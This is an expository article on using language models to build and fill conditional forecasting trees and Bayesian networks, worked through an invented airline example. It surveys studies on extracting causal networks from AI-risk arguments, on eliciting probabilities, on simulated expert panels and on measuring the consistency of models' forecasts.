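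The program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, allowed five events, and found eight outcomes. Together, these included all three wars that broke out among the six countries over the next five years, and wars between two other pairs. Hindsight may have influenced the choice of events and rules, so the result is less impressive than a forecast made in 2021 would have been. The program also treats every outcome as equally plausible and can combine only the events it has been given. A person or a language model would still have to propose those events and estimate how likely they are.

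## Arranging questions into a tree or network

A language model can propose dozens of cruxes for one ultimate question. Arranging them into a tree or network means deciding which events make others more likely, and which questions stop mattering once another is answered.

### Counting the same bad news twice

Suppose the invented airline has two cruxes, the loss of its credit line and a downgrade of its credit rating, each with a 30% chance. The chance that both happen is 20%, compared with 9% if they were independent.

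| Credit line | Rating | Chance of this combination | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Downgraded | 20% | 27.5% |
| Lost | Unchanged | 10% | 20% |
| Kept | Downgraded | 10% | 14% |
| Kept | Unchanged | 60% | 7% |

As before, the overall chance of bankruptcy is 13.1%, and it rises to 25% if the airline loses its credit line. Learning only of the downgrade raises it to 23%. If both happen, the chance is 27.5% (top row), so the downgrade adds only 2.5 points once the credit line is gone. A forecaster who treats the cruxes as separate adds 11.9 points for the credit line and 9.9 for the downgrade, and gets 34.9%. Multiplying 13.1% by the two factors (1.91 and 1.76) gives about 44%.

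In some cases the second crux adds nothing. Suppose a downgrade hurts the airline only by alarming the bank. The network then has an arrow from the downgrade to the credit line and another from the credit line to bankruptcy, but none directly from the downgrade to bankruptcy. The chance of bankruptcy is 25% if the line is lost and 8% if it is kept, whatever happens to the rating. A downgrade therefore changes the forecast only while the bank's decision is unknown, raising it from 13.1% to 19.3%. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect, and that assumption can be wrong.

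In a strict tree, each event can lead to only one other event. But a jump in the price of fuel might both alarm the bank and force the airline to drop routes. A tree then needs a copy of the fuel question in each branch, and anyone who calculates the branches separately will treat the copies as unrelated events. A network needs only one fuel question, with an arrow to each effect.

### Cutting down the table

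A question with n yes/no parents needs a table of 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten cruxes. Adding intermediate events can reduce that number. Suppose four of the ten cruxes lead to "the airline runs short of cash", three to "the airline loses many passengers" and three to "the airline cannot operate its fleet", and these three events lead to bankruptcy. The four tables have 16, 8, 8 and 8 rows, or 40 in total. The saving depends on the independence assumption that the ten cruxes affect bankruptcy only through the three intermediate events. If a strike also makes a court less willing to protect the airline from its creditors, the smaller network will omit that effect.

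Another shortcut is the *noisy-OR*, which treats each cause as having its own separate chance of bringing about the outcome. If cause i is present, it does so with probability qᵢ. A further number, q₀, covers everything that is not in the network. The outcome fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

P(U | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

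with one factor for each cause present. Ten causes need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. For the airline, q₀ is 7%, the chance of bankruptcy when neither event happens. The chances of 20% when only the credit line is lost and 14% when only the rating falls imply a q of about 14% for the credit line and 7.5% for the downgrade. The formula then gives 26% when both happen, close to the 27.5% in the full table.

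Each input to the formula must be the chance of bankruptcy when one cause is present *and the others are absent*. Using the ordinary conditional forecasts of 25% and 23% instead would count the overlap again and give 38%.

The noisy-OR also assumes that no cause makes another more dangerous. An airline might survive a strike by borrowing, or the loss of its credit line by selling tickets, but not both together. If the chance of bankruptcy were 12% after either event alone, the noisy-OR would give about 17% after both, even if the true figure were 60%. It also cannot represent an event that lowers the chance, such as a government rescue, unless someone rewords the question as the absence of a rescue.

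Asking forecasters about combinations of answers can show whether cruxes interact, like the strike and the lost credit, or are redundant, like the downgrade. McCaslin and colleagues included a survey on combinations of questions in their study of AI risk. These surveys quickly get long, since even four yes/no questions have 16 combinations of answers. Forecasters should rate the single questions and the combinations in one sitting, because a change of mind about P(U) between two surveys can look like an interaction.

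### From a written argument to a network

Researchers built such networks about AI risk by hand before trying to automate the work. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. The project drew on a long literature review and discussions with experts, and it extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its map runs from possible routes to advanced AI, through the effects of safety research, to ways people might lose control. The project also produced software for attaching probabilities to the map. The project calls a crucial disagreement a "crux", even if it isn't a question that will resolve by a given date.

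Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, tried to have language models do this work. The resulting system, AMTAIR, takes a document and extracts the network of causes implied by its argument. The thesis's chapter *AMTAIR* describes two main stages:

1. A model lists the events in the argument and writes them as an indented outline, with each effect above its causes. Ordinary software turns the outline into a graph.
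2. The software generates a question for every probability the graph needs. A model answers from the author's stated figures where they exist, and otherwise infers values from the wording.

Building the graph first lets a person correct its arrows before anyone spends time estimating probabilities. The probabilities for the same graph could also come from experts or prediction markets.

The main trial used *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith makes six claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first is that it will become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%). The next two are that there will be strong incentives to build them (80%), and that building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy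 (40%). The last three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways (65%), that this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

AMTAIR turned the report into a network of 23 events and 29 arrows on six levels, which needed answers to more than 100 probability questions. A strict tree of 23 events would have 22 arrows, so at least seven of the 29 connect events across branches. One event, the decision to deploy potentially misaligned systems, has two parents, so it needs four probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' outcomes. With strong incentives, the model put the chance of deployment at 90% if the AI deceives people and 75% if it doesn't. With weak incentives, the chances were 60% and 30%. Meyer estimates that building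 such a network by hand might take an expert days, whereas AMTAIR took minutes.

The published numbers contain errors that a simple check would have caught. The network gives humanity's disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and zero if it does not. These figures imply a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the network lists 5%. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's first three estimates, but disempowerment depends on all of the first five, which multiply to 5.4%. The model probably attached the probability of an early stage to a later one. Similarly, a small demonstration about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass gives wet grass a probability of 32.2%, which is the figure its other numbers imply for the sprinkler.

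Even with the right numbers, this would not be a conditional question tree until someone turned most of its events into questions that can be resolved. "Deployment decisions", for example, has no date or resolution criteria.

### How closely the extraction matched human work

Meyer asked two people experienced in formal logic to extract networks independently by hand, to see how much careful readers agree. One of their texts was a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI could add to existential risks. Each person needed four to six hours. An appendix to the thesis, *The Validation Frontier*, reports that they agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal links and on about 70% of the events after allowing for differences in naming. Their probabilities correlated at about 0.6, and some differed by up to 30 percentage points.

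The same appendix puts AMTAIR's structural *F1 score* at about 0.75 to 0.80 for well-organized arguments. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses items or invents them. AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 points of the experts' in 70% of cases, and its performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. These scores would put the system roughly in line with human readers, although the measures differ.

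However, the thesis doesn't give the number of documents, the data or the margins of error behind these figures, and other parts of it cast doubt on them. The chapter on AMTAIR calls comprehensive benchmarking "future work" and describes what an assessment "would likely reveal". It also claims that AMTAIR processed the Bucknall paper in under two minutes, but the appendix *Bucknall Case Study* only predicts how the system would handle that paper. The thesis's *Conclusion* describes the validation as preliminary. The scores are best read as rough impressions of a prototype built mainly with GPT-4 and Claude models from early 2025 or earlier.

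A larger test would also have to allow for more than one right answer. *The Validation Frontier* gives a hypothetical example in which two experts read the same two sentences about AI systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves. One expert reasonably draws a chain of three events, while the other, just as reasonably, draws five, with the failure of alignment as a separate cause. Engineers face a similar problem with bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of a failure on one side and its consequences on the other. Venkatesh and colleagues set out to compare bowties drawn by three open-source models with those drawn by experts, judging accuracy, completeness and ease of interpretation. They list long documents and misread technical terms among the known difficulties.

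All of these comparisons test whether a model has recovered a structure that people would find in a text. Carlsmith's argument is an easy case because he had already divided it into steps. A model that builds a tree from a question and some news articles has no such steps to follow. A tree can also copy an author's argument accurately and still be wrong about the world.

### Missing branches, reversed arrows and loops

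AMTAIR's documentation contains an example of a missing branch. According to the sample passage, general AI will lead to rapid growth in capabilities, this could produce power-seeking systems, and "without solved alignment" such systems threaten humanity. The extracted outline has four events in a single chain but omits the failure to solve alignment. A forecaster using this network would therefore have nowhere to enter the news that researchers had solved alignment. In the thesis's *Discussion*, Meyer adds that the system can extract two claims correctly but lose the connection between them if the author doesn't state it.

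A zero in a table makes omissions more serious. The Carlsmith network assigns zero probability to catastrophe without disempowerment, which is defensible because it defines catastrophe as the result of losing control of AI. In the airline's tree, a zero in the row where no listed crux happens would mean that nothing else could bankrupt the airline. The 7% in the earlier table leaves room for causes nobody has thought of. Measuring how much omitted branches harm people's forecasts requires experiments on accuracy.

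Reversed arrows are harder to notice. With only two events, an arrow in either direction can represent the same joint distribution, so the forecasts are the same and only conclusions about interventions are affected. The forecasts can change too when there are three events. If a strike and a lost credit line are unrelated causes of an airline's bankruptcy, both arrows should point to bankruptcy. Once the airline has failed, learning that there was no strike makes it more likely that it lost its credit line. If both arrows were reversed, the graph would imply that, after a bankruptcy, knowing whether there was a strike doesn't help predict whether the credit line was lost. AMTAIR's outline is vulnerable to this mistake because it places causes below their effects. A model that wrote events in the order they happen would reverse every arrow, and the graph would still pass a check for loops.

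Some arrows have no clear direction because they do not describe causes. Bucknall and a coauthor had to decide whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens causes a stable repressive regime or is part of what the term means. In the Carlsmith network, disempowerment has a probability of 100% if power-seeking reaches a sufficient scale and zero otherwise. The two nodes therefore represent the same event, and merging them would remove a level without losing information.

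A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, although they are common in real events. A downgrade may cause the airline to lose its credit line, which may lead to another downgrade. The usual solution is to give each event a date, so that a downgrade by March affects the credit line in June, which affects the rating in September. Both human readers of the Bucknall paper had trouble with feedback between AI development and international rivalry. Meyer proposes testing AMTAIR on circular arguments but reports no results.

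Dating events in this way makes a network deeper, and depth weakens the connection between early events and the ultimate question. For a simple chain, the strength of a link is the difference between the child's probability when the parent happens and when it does not. Multiplying the links gives the effect of the first event on the last. In the chain from downgrade to credit line to bankruptcy, the links are 52 points and 17 points, so a downgrade changes the chance of bankruptcy by about 9 points. In a six-level chain with five links of 50 points each, the first event would change the forecast of the last by only about 3 points, and an error in any of the five estimates would change that figure in proportion.

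## Estimating the probabilities in the tree

Once a tree's arrows are in place, it still needs probabilities. The tree for the invented airline needs three if the lost credit line is its only crux, and up to seven if a forecaster adds the downgrade. A language model can estimate them in minutes, but its answers depend on how the questions are worded and how much of the arithmetic the model does itself.

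### Three routes to a conditional probability

If the model's beliefs match the airline's joint distribution, with a 13.1% chance of bankruptcy, three kinds of question should give the same P(U|C).

| Format | What the model estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The chance of bankruptcy, supposing the airline loses its credit line | 25% |
| Joint | The chance that both events happen (7.5%) and the chance of losing the line (30%) | 7.5 / 30 = 25% |
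| Likelihood ratio | The chance of losing the line if the airline goes bankrupt (57.3%) and if it survives (25.9%), plus the chance of bankruptcy (13.1%) | 25%, by Bayes' rule |

The direct question needs only one answer, and researchers often ask people it too. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if language models had gained several new capabilities.

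The hard part is deciding what else would be different if C happened. An airline that loses its credit line probably has worse accounts than people thought, and P(U|C) should reflect that. The estimate moves too far from the unconditional one if the model also assumes a general banking crisis, or reasons that nobody would ask the question unless the airline were already failing. It moves too little if the model only repeats its usual points about fuel and passenger numbers.

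The law of total probability can reveal both mistakes. With an answer of 40%, the model's other estimates imply only a 1.6% chance of bankruptcy if the credit line remains intact, which is implausibly low for this airline. With an answer of 14%, they imply a 12.7% chance, so losing the credit line would barely change the risk.

The joint format doesn't ask the model to imagine anything, but it works badly for rare events. Suppose C has a 2% chance and the correct joint probability is 1%, so P(U|C) is 50%. An error of one point in the joint probability changes P(U|C) to 0% or 100%, and an overestimate of two points gives an impossible 150%.

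### Likelihood ratios and LEAP

The likelihood-ratio format relies on the *odds form of Bayes' rule*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Learning that C has happened changes the odds of U as follows:

P(U|C) / P(not U|C) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(C|U) / P(C|not U)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable C is if U happens than if it doesn't. The airline's odds of bankruptcy start at 13.1 / 86.9, or about 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 57.3 / 25.9, or about 2.2. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.33, or a 25% chance.

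This format suits subjects with good case histories, because a model may know, for example, how many bankrupt airlines lost their credit lines first. But the model must also consider the airlines that survived, and it can easily confuse P(C|U) with P(U|C). If it gave 25% where the 57.3% belongs, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and losing the credit line would appear to make bankruptcy slightly less likely.

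Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use likelihoods to turn a fixed collection of evidence into a forecast. LEAP stands for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting. (The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes, is an unrelated project with the same acronym.) Most forecasting systems have a model read all the evidence together and write down an answer. LEAP divides the work differently:

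1. Software calculates a starting probability, or *prior*, from historical data if a reliable record exists. Otherwise, the model usually estimates one from background knowledge without seeing the evidence.
2. The model then examines each piece of evidence in a separate call. It sees only the question and that one item, and chooses labels for how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer. It also identifies where the information originally came from.
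3. Software converts the labels into likelihoods by a fixed rule. It keeps one item from each original source, so that five articles quoting the same report count once.
4. Software combines the prior and the likelihoods by Bayes' rule. It then repeats the calculation without each item in turn, to show how much that item changed the forecast.

The separate calls prevent the model from settling on a forecast and then interpreting every item as support for it. The software can also repeat a call and give the item less weight if the labels vary. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy on most of their measures than the same models achieved when they read everything at once.

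Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the items are independent once the outcome is known. The airline's two cruxes are not independent in this way, so multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same bad news twice and gives a 40% chance of bankruptcy instead of 27.5%. LEAP's grouping by source wouldn't prevent this error, because the bank and the rating agency are separate sources reporting connected events.

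LEAP also works with past events, whereas a crux is still in the future. A tree-building system could replace the item of evidence with a hypothetical event, such as "the airline has lost its credit line", but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Filling published networks

The largest test of models' conditional estimates uses networks that other researchers had already built. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 Bayesian networks from a public collection, on subjects from healthcare to finance. They gave the models each network's arrows and a description of every event, hid the probabilities, and asked the models to estimate them.

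They compared two ways of asking for the probabilities. In the first, they asked for a row's whole distribution at once, such as 70%, 20% and 10% for an event with three possible states. In the second, they asked about each state separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. For the airline, the second method might produce 30% for bankruptcy and 90% for survival, which rescale to 25% and 75%.

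Nafar and colleagues measured error by *KL divergence*, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The simplest baseline was a uniform table, which gives every state the same probability. Asking for the probability of each state separately had lower error than this baseline for five of the eight models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and o3-mini, with p < .01). It also did better than asking for whole distributions in seven of the eight models. Telling the models to skip their written reasoning made no difference to the overall results.

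When the researchers shuffled the names of the events, so that a question might ask how lung cancer affects construction time, the models did little better than a random number generator. Their success on the real questions therefore depended on what the events meant. The researchers also tried using the probability that a model assigned to a word such as "true" as its estimate. These estimates were worse than random numbers, so a system should ask the model to state the probability in its answer.

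A uniform table is a weak baseline for a forecasting question, since nobody would start by giving an ordinary airline a 50% chance of bankruptcy. Nafar and colleagues also acknowledge that the published networks may have been in the models' training data. The models are now old, but the results still suggest which formats to try first.

Nafar and colleagues then combined the models' estimates with data. If a model gives state i a probability qᵢ, they treat this as α × qᵢ imaginary observations and add them to the real count cᵢ:

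pᵢ = (α × qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total number of real observations)

Suppose the model's estimate of 25% counts as ten imaginary airlines, of which 2.5 went bankrupt. If the records contain 20 real airlines that lost their credit, and two of them went bankrupt, the combined estimate is 4.5 / 30, or 15%. A larger α, the number of imaginary airlines, gives the model's estimate more influence.

In the 80 networks, a model's estimates combined with three data samples came closer to the published tables than 30 samples alone. Adding the model's estimates still helped at 1,000 samples, because some combinations of parents' outcomes rarely appear in the data, but at 10,000 the data alone came closer. Estimates can be combined with data in this way for airline failures, which have happened many times, but not for most cruxes about AI and human extinction, which have no such records.

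### Fitting numbers to words

In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid asking models for numbers. They argue that models estimate probabilities poorly from partial information but can make reasonable rough judgments when they know the value of every important factor.

For each of a decision's two possible outcomes, the model first writes ten sentences describing situations that would favour it. The model summarizes these sentences as factors, such as whether an airline has cheap fuel, and labels each factor's values with the outcome they support. Software removes the factors that make no difference and picks 128 random combinations of the remaining values. For each combination, the model rates both outcomes on a seven-level scale with assigned numbers: "very unlikely" (0%), "unlikely" (20%), "somewhat unlikely" (40%), "neutral" (50%), "somewhat likely" (60%), "likely" (80%) and "very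 likely" (100%).

The software now needs a number pⱼ for each factor value, the probability of the outcome given that value alone. It starts at 75% for a value that supports the outcome, 50% for a neutral value and 25% for one that opposes it. It combines the values with this formula:

P(U | all factors) = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / [(p₁ × p₂ × …) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

For example, two values at 75% together give 90%. The software adjusts the numbers until the formula's results are as close as possible to the 128 verbal ratings. Like the noisy-OR, this method avoids a huge table by assuming that the factors do not interact.

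To test the estimates, Feng and colleagues used 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. Human annotators had judged which condition favoured it more, or whether the two were equal. Each system estimated a probability for each condition separately, and was scored on how well the comparison between them matched the annotators' judgment. BIRD had an F1 score of 0.59 with each of two Llama models. GPT-4, reasoning step by step and stating a probability directly, scored 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.33 expected from guessing.

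Much of that gap comes from judging the conditions separately, since GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both at once and chose between them. The fitting step contributed little. With the newer Llama model, leaving every factor at its starting value of 75%, 50% or 25% lowered the score only from 0.59 to 0.57, so most of the benefit came from listing the factors and combining them by a formula. The test measured agreement with people about everyday situations rather than accuracy about future events.

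The method would need some changes to work in a question tree. Its scale has no values between 0% and 20%, but the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of extinction at 0.25%. BIRD also treats all values of an unknown factor as equally likely. For the airline, this would mean a 50% chance of losing the credit line, which would raise the chance of bankruptcy from 13.1% to 16.5%. A tree could use its own P(C) instead.

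### Averaging runs and simulating panels

A model may answer the same question with 18% in one run and 31% in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this random variation. Averaging the joint distributions, rather than the conditional probabilities themselves, keeps the estimates coherent and gives less weight to runs that considered the condition unlikely. For example, one run might give the airline a 10% chance of losing its credit line and a 50% chance of bankruptcy if it does, while another gives 50% and 20%. The simple average of the two conditional estimates is 35%. But the average chance of both events happening is 7.5%, and the average chance of losing the line is 30%, which implies a conditional probability of 25%.

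A panel adds variety by giving each run a different persona, and sometimes by letting the runs see each other's arguments. SaferAI used simulated panels to fill in risk models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine Bayesian networks, each covering the number of attackers, how often they try, whether they succeed and how much damage they do. For each step of an attack, the estimators gave the chance of success, assuming the previous step had succeeded and the attackers' AI could solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Because an attack fails if any step fails, the rows of the probability tables that cover what happens after a failed step can stay empty.

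Human experts filled in only one of the nine networks. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. The network had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a rationale. The experts revised their answers after a discussion led by superforecasters. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this network cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

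The researchers created the simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different specialisms in cybersecurity. On the network that both groups filled in, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiplied through the network, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

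The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this may only be because five personas on one model are less diverse than nine people. Some of the simulated experts' answers implied that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

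In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the exercise with panels of five personas on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.1. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus. The models' probabilities were again close to the human experts', but the models did not always underestimate quantities. For attackers with the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimate was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Opus's was 175.

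Lorenz and Fritz's most useful finding for question trees is that most personas misread a condition that was not stated explicitly. For a question about the size of ransom payments, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts estimated the payment assuming that the victim pays. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from about $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

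Averaging would not have revealed this mistake, and discussion made it worse. After seeing a summary of the panel's answers, the only Opus persona that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, so that reasoning is worth keeping.

They also found that the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of persona. In the first round, answers differed by 2.4 points per task between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models with the same persona. After discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. A system that averages only one model's runs will therefore look more certain than it should.

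*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a specialist workshop, treats simulated experts as a possible supplement to, or replacement for, human experts. It recommends using them in a structured process like those human panels follow. A reader of SaferAI's summary questioned the whole approach and guessed that experts would do better if asked directly for the total damage. SaferAI has not yet compared its networks with real incidents, so its results can't show whether the reader is right.

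### The branch that never happens

A conditional estimate can be scored against real events only if its condition comes true, so a larger tree leaves more of its estimates untested. For example, a question with ten yes/no parents has a probability table with 1,024 rows, and the condition in only one of those rows can come true.

Even that row yields only one outcome. If the airline loses its credit and goes bankrupt, 25% may still have been the right estimate, since an event with that probability should happen one time in four. To check the figure, a researcher needs many similar forecasts whose conditions came true. If each condition has a 10% chance, the researcher can score about 100 of every 1,000 forecasts. These give a fair test of the conditions that happened, but common conditions will dominate the sample, which will include few of the unlikely events that would change a forecast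 most.

Estimates for a question about the year 2100 can't be scored for decades, even on the branch that comes true. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as agreement with experts or market prices, or whether a model's estimates contradict each other. Lorenz and Fritz also used related quantities with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a set of security problems and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Each rate summarizes results on at least 40 problems, and some on about 1,500, whereas the airline will face its credit-line deadline only once.

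## How often models' estimates contradict each other

Researchers can check a model's estimates for contradictions before any outcome is known. They write several questions whose probabilities must obey a known rule, ask the model each one in a separate call, and measure how far the answers depart from the rule. Three rules matter most for question trees.

| Rule | Equation | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
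| Product rule | P(C) × P(U\|C) = P(C and U) | 30% × 25% = 7.5% |
| Chained conditionals | P(A) × P(B\|A) × P(U\|A and B) = P(A and B and U) | 30% × 66.7% × 27.5% = 5.5% |
| Law of total probability | P(C) × P(U\|C) + P(not C) × P(U\|not C) = P(U) | 7.5% + 5.6% = 13.1% |

In the second row, A is the downgrade, B is the loss of the credit line and U is bankruptcy. A crux's value of information is calculated from these numbers, so an error in any of them distorts it too.

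### Generating the questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of test for ten rules, including the three above. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions written from news articles, all of which had resolved by late August 2024. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions, such as whether each of two events will happen, whether the first will happen if the second does, and whether both will happen.

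Combining questions at random can produce absurd results, such as asking about SpaceX's future value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The researchers therefore had a model score the combinations for relevance and kept the highest-scoring ones. They used another model call to reject sets whose resolution criteria did not match the intended rule. Each forecaster then answered 500 sets per rule, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 because of its cost.

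Some surviving pairs were still loosely connected. One pair combines the question of whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion with the condition that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. A model that ignores the condition will give the same answer either way, which satisfies the law of total probability. Real cruxes are a harder test because the condition is supposed to change the answer.

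### Pricing a contradiction

Suppose a model gives the airline a 25% chance of going bankrupt and, in another call, a 60% chance of surviving. If these were betting prices, a trader could pay 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the airline goes bankrupt and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it survives. One ticket must pay out, so the trader makes 15 cents whatever happens.

A bookmaker who never changed these prices would lose money without limit. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln(p₁) − ln(p₀) dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. They measure inconsistency by the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

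Here the best strategy is to move bankruptcy to 32% and survival to 68%. If the airline fails, the trader gains 24.8 cents on the first question and loses 22.2 cents on the second. If it survives, the trader loses 9.9 cents and gains 12.5 cents. The guaranteed profit is 2.6 cents either way. With a for the stated chance of an event and b for the stated chance of its opposite, the general formula is

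profit = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

The researchers count a violation when a trader could make a profit of at least one cent, which is roughly the profit available if a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Estimates of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but they allow a profit of 5.7 cents. This strictness suits trees with rare events, where a few percentage points can multiply a risk.

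The second measure, called *frequentist*, allows for chance. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster who runs 400 simulations of the future and reports how often each event happens. Such a forecaster's estimates would contradict each other slightly by chance, so the measure counts a violation only when the gap is more than 2.58 times its standard deviation. The airline forecaster who said 10% when the other three numbers implied 13.1% would pass, because that gap is only 1.6 standard deviations. A model can therefore pass the test and still have a tree that needs correcting.

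### How often the 2024 models failed

The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all now several generations old. The table gives the share of question sets on which two of them gave estimates that allowed a guaranteed profit of at least one cent. The last column covers a separate collection of invented questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

| Rule | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
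|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Chained conditionals | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 35% |
| An event and its opposite | 58% | 52% | 49% |

On the first three rules, o1-mini's average guaranteed profit was 3 to 7 cents. It had more violations by the frequentist measure, failing 45% to 71% of the sets for those rules. But o1-mini did about as badly on an event and its opposite, which involves no conditional forecast, so conditionals can't fully explain the violations.

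Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. For the product rule, the correlation between betting profit and Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. (Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means that consistency and accuracy went together.) For chained conditionals, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. They were much weaker for the law of total probability, the most useful rule for checking a crux, at 0.20 and −0.11. With the frequentist measure, these rose to 0.77 and 0.06.

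The high figures are less impressive than they look because they come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, built from nine models, and are among the best of 40 correlations. Better models may also be better at both tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so general ability probably accounts for part of the relationship. Adjusting a model's forecasts to obey particular rules also did not reliably improve their accuracy.

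### Measurements on newer models

More recent models still contradict themselves on real forecasting questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including its opposite and, where possible, a complete list of alternative outcomes. The researchers checked 150 of these sets by hand and found no logical mistakes, so badly written questions are unlikely to explain the contradictions.

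The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the models' totals had a root-mean-square error of 22 percentage points. For complete lists of three or more outcomes, the error was 47 points. The average errors were smaller, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest ones. The result for longer lists matters for trees because the four cells of the airline's joint distribution are such a list.

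*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results, with most models doing very well on two consistency scores, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Neither score involves conditional forecasts, and Yuan and colleagues did not test them either.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current models' estimates obey the law of total probability. One item concerns an invented textile plant that may close. The prompt gives the track records of three news sources and what each has reported about the plant. In separate calls, the model estimates the chance of closure (correct answer 30.7%), the chance that a particular source is careful (25.8%), and the chance of closure if that source is careful (11.4%) or careless (37.4%). The last three correct answers imply the first.

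GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other estimates by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Other models did worse, especially when the prompt used words like "usually" instead of numbers and the answer depended on several linked claims. On those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%.

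These results look much better than those for o1-mini, but the tests are too different for the comparison to measure progress. Potash's prompts contain all the relevant evidence, whereas a forecaster has to find evidence and may find different articles for each question. Neither Potash nor Yuan and colleagues tested current models' conditional forecasts of real events, which a tree needs.

More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third. Training on the outcomes of forecasting questions may help more. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that it reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' test.

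### Random noise and systematic error

A contradiction may come from *noise*, which changes from one run to the next, or from *systematic error*, which returns every time. Averaging several runs reduces only the noise. If the noise is independent between runs, the expected squared gap after averaging k runs is

b² + s²/k

where b is the systematic gap and s² is the variance of the noise. Ten runs can remove at most 90% of the squared gap, and they come close to that only when b is small.

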